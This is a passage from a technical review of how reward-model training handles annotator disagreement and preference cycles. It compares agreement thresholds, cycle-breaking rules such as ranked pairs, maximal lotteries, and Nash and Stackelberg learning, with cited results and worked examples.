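| AI agent sessions, second panel | 3 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Reddit summaries, hardest | 3 | 100% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, overall | 3 | 100% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Reddit summaries, easiest | 3 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| MultiPref | 4 | – | – | At most 61% | At most 61% |
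| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | – | – | – | At most 76% |
| Sexism labels | 6 | 88% | At least 50% | At least 50% | About 33% |

(The last column replaces a 100% threshold, which would keep nothing, since no share can exceed 100%.)

With three annotators, a 64% threshold keeps every comparison, while a 67% threshold keeps about half. Larger panels allow results in between. Suppose every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally common among comparisons, which would make two annotators agree two-thirds of the time. With ten annotators, a 64% threshold would then keep 73% of comparisons, a 75% threshold 55%, and a unanimity rule only 18%. With a very large panel, a 64% threshold would keep 72% and a 75% threshold 50%. These losses are substantial, but far smaller than those Tovey described for random rankings, which left datasets empty.

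Developers can raise agreement by asking a narrower question. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of reward models by having three annotators judge each pair of responses against a written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was invalid, but only another 15% because the preferences conflicted. However, the criterion fixes in advance what matters in an answer, and people often disagree about that.

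### Mostly taste, with some error

Zhang and colleagues worked out why annotators had split by reading examples from both datasets. A single disagreement could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
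| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and more annotators would not have revealed a correct length. Disagreements about errors are different, because one annotator may have missed a mistake that another caught. But errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements.

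*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that discarding a comparison because people disagree about it assumes that it has a single correct label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that several responses to a prompt may be acceptable, while training selects only one as the target. Careless labeling and real disagreement both lower the agreement share, so it can't distinguish between them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring the two separately by checking whether each annotator answers consistently when a question is repeated or reworded. That requires repeated questions, which few datasets include.

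A threshold is also more likely to discard close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often changed their minds about slight preferences, so it tested its models only on comparisons where someone had called one response much better. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the distinctions that are hardest for a reward model.

Filtering by agreement among AI judges discards some clear comparisons and keeps some with the wrong label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trained a model to correct grammar, using only comparisons on which three AI judges were unanimous. Four people then checked 50 of the kept comparisons and 50 of the discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept comparisons and 19 of the discarded ones, so the filter favored clearer cases but still removed some that people found clear. In 7 of the 31 kept comparisons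 with a human consensus, the AI judges had unanimously chosen the opposite label.

Removing contested comparisons doesn't teach a reward model that annotators disagree about them. The model still has to score both responses, and it will do so based on what it learned from other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on contested comparisons clearly favor one response. When they trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where annotators clearly agreed, and by 1.22 where they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training on every individual label and predicting a range of scores for each response, which requires the labels that a threshold would remove.

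### Fewer links between responses

With more than two responses per prompt, discarding comparisons can also leave some responses unconnected. Four responses have six possible comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 60% chance of surviving, the surviving comparisons connect all four responses on 77% of prompts. They determine the complete ranking on 22%, because that requires all three comparisons between neighbors in the ranking to survive. At a 45% survival rate, these figures fall to 50% and 9%.

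The second figure is probably too optimistic in both cases, because neighbors in a ranking tend to be close in quality, so panels are most likely to split on them. A reward model can still rank an unconnected response by generalizing from other prompts. But developers who paid for six comparisons per prompt to rank four responses would often not get a complete ranking.

### Whose judgments go missing

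Suppose 20% of annotators prefer B to A, and the other 80% prefer A to B. If one random annotator labels each such comparison, 20% of the labels reflect the minority's view. Taking the majority vote of a random panel of three reduces this to 10.4%, and keeping only unanimous panels reduces it to 1.5%.

| Minority's share of annotators | Labels that favor it: one annotator | Majority of three | Unanimous panels only |
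|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 7.3% |

A threshold offers minorities some protection that majority voting doesn't. If the whole population judged every comparison, a 75% threshold would let a minority of 30% block any label it opposed. The minority could not get its own preference into the data, but the model would not be trained directly against that preference. A minority of 20% would be too small to block a label.

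Several recent studies look at which views disappear when developers combine labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) learned readable rules for what different demographic groups consider unsafe. Most groups had rules that flagged content the majority had labeled safe. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators of HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, disagreed mostly about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. Modeling each annotator separately, a common suggestion for preserving minority views, widened the gap in agreement on these cases.

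Those studies concern majority voting, but *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, also criticizes high agreement as a goal. A project can most easily reach a high agreement score by removing the annotators or labels that differ. The review argues that the remaining consensus tends to reflect a Western, white and male perspective. Small panels can make this worse. In simulations, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) found that majority voting amplified existing differences between groups with fewer than about 15 annotators.

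Discarding data doesn't always harm representation, however. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used PRISM to train models on a smaller, demographically representative panel of raters, which gave better results than using all the available raters. Unlike an agreement threshold, which keeps comparisons that people already agree on, this method selects people by their demographics.

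### Does training on agreement help?

Gooding and Mansoor ran the earliest direct test. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the Reddit summaries that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's range of agreement, and one was a random sample. All four sets were the same size, so the results don't depend on how much data a filter removes.

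The reward model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the model ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts, and 0 means no relationship.

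| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

They think this is because people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model learns little about coherence or relevance from obvious differences. They suggest generating easy comparisons automatically and saving human effort for the hard ones. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the one trained on the full range of agreement again gave the best results, and the one trained on the lowest agreement gave the worst.

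The correlations with factual consistency are probably quite noisy. Gooding and Mansoor report that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the full-range set, yet their correlations were 0.69 and 0.35. The evidence against training on the comparisons with the least agreement is much stronger than the evidence for choosing a mixture of agreement levels over the highest agreement alone.

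A newer experiment found almost no difference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of social chatbots, had three annotators judge each comparison for how engaging the responses were. The developers trained reward models on only the unanimous comparisons, on all three labels for every comparison, or on one random label for each. They tried two types of model, one that scores each response separately and one that looks at both together. These are the accuracies on unanimous test comparisons:

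| Training labels | Separate scores | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One at random | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The unanimous test set should favor a model trained on unanimous labels, but that model's largest advantage was 0.8 percentage points. The filtered set achieved this with fewer comparisons, although a developer has to pay for three labels on every comparison to find out which are unanimous. If annotators agree 73% of the time, a budget of 30,000 labels covers either 30,000 comparisons with one label each or about 5,950 unanimous ones. About 13.5% of the single labels would differ from a panel's majority choice, but this experiment suggests that a reward model can average out such errors.

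Agreement was much more useful for testing than for training. Training seemed to improve accuracy by at most 2.4 points on test comparisons with one random label, and by up to 5.8 on unanimous ones. If half of all comparisons split two to one, even a model that always predicted the majority would match only 83% of randomly chosen labels. The developers caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They required consensus for data on when a chatbot should generate an image.

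*RA-DPO* found that training only on unanimous examples gave worse results with the amount of data held fixed. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With 554 training examples, a model trained on randomly selected unanimous examples did 3.0 percentage points worse than one trained on a random selection from all the data. Training on the unanimous examples that the model was most uncertain about did 6.5 points worse. These results come from one Llama model and a classification task, but they support the idea that unanimous examples cover too narrow a range.

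The largest reported loss is harder to interpret. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on a five-point scale. They then used DPO to make seven models less toxic, combining the toxicity ratings in five ways:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity score |
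|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the responses, so the full-agreement set had only about 260 of the original 1,761. Its poor result may be due more to the lack of data than to requiring agreement. Two people who rate a response 4 and 5 also count as disagreeing here, although they might choose the same response in a comparison. The comparison between averages and majority ratings is more informative. Averages worked much better, even though both methods give at most one rating per response. Averages retain some information about how much people disagreed.

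### Filters that use a model's agreement

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the best-known success of filtering, uses a different kind of agreement. It started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, with the human-verified ones as examples. Over eight rounds, the developers looked for comparisons like those the current reward model got wrong and added them to the training data, for a total of about one million.

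The second stage applied the result to tens of millions of other comparisons without further human work. If the reward model was confident in a recorded label, *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept that comparison unchanged. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, helped decide what else to keep. One resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model tested, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

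This is good evidence for careful data selection, but it doesn't show whether to require agreement between people. The filter checked labels against a model, and the project also added corrected labels, so the improvement could come from the filter or the corrections. The new reward models also started from newer language models than some of their competitors.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) similarly checked five existing datasets against a reward model. In four of them, the model's ranking matched the recorded preference only 70–80% of the time. They built a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and performed better on key benchmarks. But they also selected for prompt quality and task type, and found that filtering on just one of these signals was not enough.

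Filters can also be too strict. *Users as Annotators* (2025) removed the least attentive users instead of the most contested comparisons. Performance was best at an intermediate cutoff, which varied with the mix of users. Lower cutoffs kept careless labels that hurt performance, and higher ones left too little data.

### Gains from removing cycles

Most of these experiments can't show whether removing cycles helps. The sexism labels offer only two options per text, so they can't form cycles. Ali and colleagues' ratings can't either, because each method of combining them gives every response a score. Gooding and Mansoor worked with summaries, whose comparisons could form cycles, but they selected comparisons by agreement without checking for any, so the effect of removing cycles can't be separated from the other effects of filtering.

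Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *ELSPR*. They used one AI model, Qwen2.5-Max, to compare responses from 14 language models, showing it each pair in both orders. Wherever preferences formed a cycle, they ranked the responses in it by number of wins and removed the labels that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained a smaller model as a judge on the remaining data and compared it with one trained on all the data and another trained on a random 80%.

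Removing the contradictory labels made the new judge more consistent. When it compared responses from seven other language models, an average of 47% of the responses were involved in some inconsistency, down from 60% with all the data. Deleting labels at random left the figure at 60%, so the improvement did not come from having less data. But agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about 15 of the roughly 2,500 human labels in the test.

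Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cycles. The filter also removed labels that changed when the responses switched places, which are errors whether or not they belong to a cycle. The measure of inconsistency also counts some patterns of ties. The main benefit would not carry over to an ordinary reward model, because its scores can't form a cycle.

A better experiment would start with panels that judged every pair among several responses. One training set would drop the comparison with the least agreement in each cycle. Another would drop the same number of equally contested comparisons that belong to no cycle, and a third would drop comparisons at random. If a reward model trained on the first set did better than one trained on the second, the difference would be due to cycles. The effect may well be small, since cycles probably involve only a few percent of triples, while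 a unanimity rule discards about half of all comparisons.

### Without contradictions, score gaps keep growing

Removing every cycle has the side effect that no finite set of scores is the best fit in Bradley–Terry training. The loss on a label is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. Without cycles, responses can be scored so that each preferred response is ahead of the one it was compared with. Doubling those scores doubles every gap and lowers every loss. With repeated doubling, the total loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

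Contradictory labels limit how far training can widen the gap between two responses. If two of three annotators prefer A to B and training uses all three labels, the best gap is 0.69, because a larger one would increase the loss on the dissenting label more than it reduced the loss on the other two. A cycle similarly limits the gaps between its responses, since widening one must narrow another. Using a single majority label for each comparison and then removing the cycles eliminates both limits.

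In practice, the gap Δ grows slowly. The gradient that widens it is σ(−Δ), which is 27% of its maximum at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. With a constant step size, training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to a large gap. Developers usually stop well before that or add a penalty for large scores. For a single comparison with a penalty of (λ/2)Δ², the gap settles at 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and at 5.2 when λ is 0.001. Its size then depends on the developer's settings, not on how many annotators agreed.

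Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On MultiPref comparisons with high agreement, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the preferred response an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on all labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%. The reward gaps between responses stayed finite partly because a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, where labels may conflict.

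Filtering can inflate the gaps even when they are finite. Suppose a share p of the population prefers A to B, and many independent random panels of three judge the pair. Individual annotators favor A at odds of p to 1 − p, while unanimous panels favor it at odds of p³ to (1 − p)³. The Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of these odds, so keeping only unanimous panels triples it. If 80% of the population prefers A, the gap rises from 1.39 to 4.16, and the reward model predicts that 98.5% prefer A.

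The language model then learns a stronger preference than people hold. In the standard method, a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its original behavior. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the best trade-off, which implies that training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). With β = 1 and 80% support, the odds should rise fourfold, but after filtering they rise 64-fold. Tripling β would undo the inflation in this example. DPO has the same problem more directly, because its score gaps are changes in the language model's own probabilities, so an unlimited gap means driving the rejected response's probability toward zero relative to the preferred one's.

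Guo and colleagues limit the gaps by also training on ties. They extend the Bradley–Terry formula so that a tie is most likely when two scores are equal. Each tie in the data therefore pulls the two scores together. This worked better than ordinary DPO in their tests on two language models, with ties making up as much as 30% of the training data. A developer could treat comparisons that fail an agreement threshold as ties, although an even split between people with strong opposing preferences differs from a tie.

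## Can cycles be broken or tolerated without one threshold for all the data?

A single threshold discards close comparisons from every prompt, although probably only a small share of prompts contain a cycle. Developers could instead break the cycles in just those prompts, or train the language model in a way that doesn't need one score per response. Either option is worthwhile only if it works better than leaving the cycles in, because ordinary reward-model training still produces a ranking when the data contain a cycle.

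To compare the methods, suppose twenty annotators rank three responses: nine rank them ABC, five CAB, three BCA and three CBA. Then 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A.

### What an ordinary reward model does with a cycle

When majorities form a cycle, Bradley–Terry training still ranks responses by their average support against the others, as long as every pair appears equally often in the data. This way of ranking is called Borda count, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, and the average is a response's Borda score:

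| Response | Support against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% against B, 45% against C | 57.5% | 0.20 |
| C | 55% against A, 40% against B | 47.5% | −0.07 |
| B | 30% against A, 60% against C | 45.0% | −0.13 |

The model therefore ranks the responses A, C, B. This order contradicts two of the three majorities, the 60% who prefer B to C and the 55% who prefer C to A. The order A, B, C would contradict only the 55%.

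Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the Borda result. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each response's average predicted support must equal its average actual support (counting each response as tied with itself). Average predicted support increases with a response's fitted score, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo had already found the underlying equality for tournament results in 1929.

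The ranking depends on which pairs annotators happen to judge. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the model puts A first if the data contain no comparisons between A and C, B first if they contain none between A and B, and C first if they contain none between B and C.

Near-copies of a response can also change the ranking. If the language model had produced three almost identical versions of C, B's average support would rise to 52.5%, because B does well against each of them, and A's would fall to 51.3%. B would move from last place to first without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the loss that gives less weight to near-copies, but it requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

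If developers train on majority labels instead of the full split of votes, the ranking depends on how many comparisons each response wins. Here each response wins one, so all three get the same score, whether a majority is 70% or 55%. Dong and colleagues cite a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss, by Hollender and Kraiczy, that follows the majorities when they are consistent with one another.

Borda count can be defended even when it overrules a majority, because it favors responses that most people find acceptable. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), three of five people rank the colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Borda count picks red, although a majority put blue first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure, partly because blue would win if green were not an option. But two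 people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so red could be a reasonable compromise.

### Breaking the cycle on one prompt

Developers who want to respect as many majorities as possible can raise the threshold separately for each prompt until the cycle breaks. In the example, the cycle breaks at 55%, because the share who prefer C to A no longer exceeds the threshold. The other two comparisons remain and give the ranking A, B, C. A threshold of two-thirds, the worst-case bound, would also drop B over C and leave C unranked. On a prompt with no cycle, the threshold stays at one half and removes only ties.

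A prompt-level threshold can still discard comparisons that belong to no cycle if their majorities are smaller than the one that must be removed to break a cycle. In Okumura's five-option example, the 64% threshold that broke every cycle also removed all four comparisons with option d.

Ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, avoids this loss. It goes through the comparisons from the largest majority to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In Okumura's example it skips only the two 64% majorities that prefer c to a and e, and the other eight comparisons produce the complete ranking a, e, b, c, d. In the three-response example it keeps the 70% and 60% majorities and skips the 55% one, which again gives the ranking A, B, C.

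Another approach is to remove the set of links with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycle, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback arc set. A natural weight is the majority's lead, such as 40 points for a 70–30 split. With three responses this also removes the weakest link, but with four it can give a different answer from ranked pairs. Suppose that:

- 60% prefer A to B
- 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer B to D
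- 58% prefer C to A, and 58% prefer D to A
- 52% prefer C to D

Every cycle here includes A over B. Ranked pairs keeps that link because it is stronger than the two 58% majorities, drops those two, and ranks the options A, B, C, D. The minimum feedback arc set contains only A over B, because its 20-point lead is smaller than the other two majorities' combined lead of 32 points. Removing it gives B, C, D, A, which moves A from first place to last.

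Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but a typical prompt has few enough responses that a computer can check every possible ranking. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and nine have 362,880.

### Why the smaller majority should give way

In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) argue that when a group cannot follow all of its majorities, it should override smaller ones in favor of larger ones. They call this principle supermajority efficiency. They compare rankings by how many majorities each one agrees with at each level of support, such as 55% or more, or 60% or more. One ranking dominates another if its count is at least as high at every level and higher at one or more levels. A ranking is supermajority efficient if no other ranking dominates it.

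For three responses, this usually leaves one ranking. ABC overrules only the 55% majority, CAB only the 60% majority, and BCA only the 70% majority, so ABC dominates the other two. It also dominates the Bradley–Terry order ACB, which overrules both the 55% and 60% majorities.

With four or more responses, several rankings can be efficient. In the four-response example, ABCD agrees with three majorities of at least 60% and BCDA with only two, but BCDA agrees with more majorities in total, five to four. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how many small majorities are worth one large one. Nehring and Pivato describe a family of rules that raise each lead to a power before adding the leads up. A power of 1 gives the minimum feedback arc set, and very high powers give ranked pairs. In this example, the answer switches from BCDA to ABCD at a power of about 3.1. Nehring and Pivato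 find it attractive to give large majorities extra weight, especially near unanimity.

The argument assumes that every comparison matters equally. If A and C differed in safety while the other pairs differed only in style, a developer might have good reason to respect the 55% who prefer C to A. Nehring and Pivato also think majority reasoning is more plausible for settling a disagreement than for measuring how much people benefit from each option. A developer who wants to measure benefit might prefer Borda count.

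### Small panels rarely identify the weakest link

Breaking a cycle by removing its weakest link requires identifying that link, and most annotation panels are too small for this. A consistent annotator supports at most two links of a three-way cycle, so five annotators cast at most ten votes for the three links. Each link needs at least three votes for a majority, so the votes must be 3, 3 and 3 or 4, 3 and 3, and at least two links tie for weakest. On a panel of three, all three links tie. The smallest panel that can have a single weakest link has seven annotators, with votes of 5, 5 and 4.

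When links tie, developers can drop all of them, as a prompt-level threshold does, or choose one arbitrarily. Even with a larger panel, the link with the fewest votes can be the wrong one to drop. In the twenty-annotator example, twelve annotators prefer B to C and eleven prefer C to A. If one annotator had ranked the responses CBA instead of ABC, B over C would have been the weakest link, and the repaired ranking would have been C, A, B, with C first instead of last.

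Repairing the cycle also makes the reward model more confident than the votes justify. Once the preference for C over A is removed, Bradley–Terry training can fit the other two splits exactly. The model then multiplies their odds, 7 to 3 and 6 to 4, and predicts that 78% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 45% do. Without the repair, it would have predicted 57%.

### Tests of selective repair

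Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested repair on the judgments of AI models. With four candidate responses per prompt, GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. Their method has a judge compare every pair of responses and then applies a fast approximation to the minimum feedback arc set:

1. Put any response that loses to none of the others at the top of the ranking, and any response that beats none of them at the bottom.
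2. If neither kind remains, choose the response with the most wins minus losses and place it next from the top.
3. Repeat until every response has a place, then delete the judgments that contradict the ranking.
4. Give each response a reward equal to its wins minus its losses among the remaining judgments.

For up to eight responses the repair takes less than a millisecond, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for the judge's comparisons.

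They used these rewards to train two Qwen3 models on 1,000 prompts, and compared repair with several other ways of turning the same kind of feedback into rewards. Repair gave the best result on 10 of 14 benchmark measures, but the gains were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the larger model scored 52.9 with repair and 52.0 with chess-style Elo ratings, and both figures have an uncertainty of 1.1.

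The method treats cycles as random mistakes by the judge, so these results don't show how to handle real disagreement among people. It also gives every judgment the same weight, so the choice of which judgment to delete from an isolated three-way cycle is arbitrary. The responses then get rewards of 1, 0 and −1, although nothing in the judgments distinguishes them.

Yu and colleagues' filter avoids the arbitrary choice by treating responses with equal numbers of wins as tied, so an isolated three-way cycle loses all three labels. Developers can also correct labels instead of deleting them. Skywork-Reward-V2's developers did this, though not specifically to remove cycles. No published experiment seems to have tried ranked pairs or prompt-level thresholds on human panels' votes.

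### Answering with a lottery

Other methods allow cycles and don't give each response a single score. A maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965, assigns each response a probability, chosen so that no response or mixture of responses beats the lottery on average. If one response beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%.

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority's lead in the comparison between the other two. The leads in the example are 40 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 10 for C over A:

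- A gets 20/70, or 29%.
- B gets 10/70, or 14%.
- C gets 40/70, or 57%.

To check this, compare the lottery with always answering A. The lottery produces C, which leads A by 10 points, 57% of the time, and B, which trails A by 40 points, 14% of the time, so the gain and loss cancel exactly. C is the most likely answer even though ranked pairs puts it last. Only B beats C, and B has to be rare because it loses so badly to A.

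Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such a lottery. During training, a preference model compares the language model's responses with its own earlier ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the ideal result is a maximal lottery, as long as indifferent annotators choose at random. They then tested this on a small Gemma model by asking it for its favorite color. The training data were 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population equally divided among three rotated rankings. After ordinary training, the model always gave the same arbitrary color, while after a form of Nash learning it gave each color about a third of the time.

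Lotteries also have a theoretical advantage when there is no cycle. Suppose each annotator's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably annotators choose the response that satisfies them more. Halpern and colleagues report that for large η, the best possible average satisfaction can be up to about η/2 times the average under a maximal lottery. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller factor. For ordinary reward-model training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the worst-case factor is at least about η.

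Training with a model that judges pairs directly takes more computation. Such a model needs on the order of K² evaluations to score K responses, while a reward model needs K. Pásztor and colleagues add that training against an opponent that keeps changing can slow convergence. Near-copies also remain a problem. Adding an exact duplicate doesn't change the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

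### Is a random answer acceptable?

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency and reliability. For example, two patients who ask the same question might receive conflicting advice.

One reply is that language models already choose their words partly at random, and that a pure lottery mixes responses only when no response beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also argue that when a cycle is evenly balanced, always giving the same answer favors one group for no good reason.

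These replies are convincing for matters of taste, such as the style of a poem, but less so for advice that people will act on. A developer could compute the lottery and always give its most likely answer, but in the example that would be C, and 60% of annotators prefer B to C. Lotteries also don't represent minorities in proportion to their size. A response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative gets a probability of 100%.

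### A first answer and a better second one

Pásztor and colleagues' method, Stackelberg learning, can give a definite answer even when preferences form a cycle. It trains two roles, which can share one language model. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to produce one that people would prefer. The leader learns to give an answer that is hard to improve on.

In the example the leader chooses A, because its worst result is the mildest: 45% prefer A to C, while only 40% prefer C to B and 30% prefer B to A. The follower answers A with C, and C with B. Someone who keeps asking for an improvement therefore sees all three responses, in the order A, C, B. This table shows how many of the twenty annotators would have seen their favorite response by then:

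| Answers seen | Random draws from the lottery | Leader, then follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 45% |
| 2 | 59% | 85% |
| 3 | 71% | 100% |

Much of the advantage in later rounds comes from not repeating answers. A developer using a lottery could get part of that advantage by excluding answers the user has already seen.

In experiments on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, a preference model based on HelpSteer2 rated the leader's answers about equal to those from Nash learning. It rated the follower's answers above the leader's 60.5% of the time and above those from Nash learning 59% of the time. When Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. But on a test of following precise instructions, accuracy fell from 67% before training to 62% for the follower,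 while it rose to 72% for the leader.

The follower improves on the first answer by generating a second, so each reply takes more computation. Like Nash learning, the method also depends on a preference model that represents people's preferences accurately. If that model has learned a cycle from labeling errors, the follower will still choose its answers according to that cycle.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

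*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* splits preferences into two parts, a ranking and a cycle. Its model predicts the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ as

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

The first part is an ordinary difference between scores. In the second part, v(y) is a list of numbers that describes the response, and W is a matrix that makes this part change sign when the two responses swap places. The second part can favor A over B, B over C and C over A at once.

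The log-odds in the example are 0.85 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. They split exactly into scores of 0.22 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.07 for C, plus a cyclic term of 0.48 on each link. For A over B, the score difference of 0.36 plus 0.48 gives 0.85 after rounding. The scores rank the responses A, C, B, as Borda count does, and the cyclic term restores the majorities for B over C and C over A, which that ranking contradicts.

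The model needs to process each response only once, so the compute it uses grows in proportion to the number of responses. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, its average accuracy beat the best competing model's by 1.2 percentage points with a small Gemma model and 0.9 with a larger Llama model. Those gains are modest, and removing parts of the design changed the results by similar amounts, sometimes improving them. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, so it provides little evidence about cycles.

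The separation is also imperfect in practice. It requires the response descriptions v(y) to average to zero, but in one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic term probably included some of the ordinary ranking.

To train a language model on the cyclic part of these preferences as well as the ranking, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses a form of Nash learning that starts with the ranking alone and gradually adds the cyclic part. With the small Gemma model supplying the preferences, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 44.8%, 1.75 points higher than using both parts from the start.

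### Keeping several criteria apart

Some cycles arise because people combine several criteria into one judgment. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge compare responses separately on each item of a checklist written for the prompt. On 100 prompts, this produced fewer cycles than asking for one overall verdict, but didn't eliminate them.

They then look for a language model that performs as well as possible on its worst criterion. Standard Nash learning can't find one, because the result depends on who moves first, a problem that David Blackwell identified in 1956. Suppose response X is more accurate and response Y is briefer. A model that moves first does best by giving each answer half the time, but it then wins only 25% of the time on accuracy against a rival that always answers X. If the model moves second, it can copy the rival's probabilities and guarantee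 itself 50% on each criterion. With a single criterion, the order of moves would make no difference.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues solve this by penalizing the rival for departing from a reference model. The penalty gives an exact formula for the strongest rival, so they don't have to train one. For each prompt, they find the criterion on which the language model does worst against that rival and train the model to improve on it.

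Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2. Using one overall verdict instead raised it to 44.2, and adding up the checklist scores raised it to 42.5. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the version trained with one overall verdict scored slightly higher, at 38.2% to 37.6%. The model's average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell by about a point.

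The method needs many more judgments, since the judge scores every pair on every checklist item and repeats each judgment five times. It also changes whose preferences count, because an AI model wrote the checklists and training can concentrate on any single item, however few people care about it.
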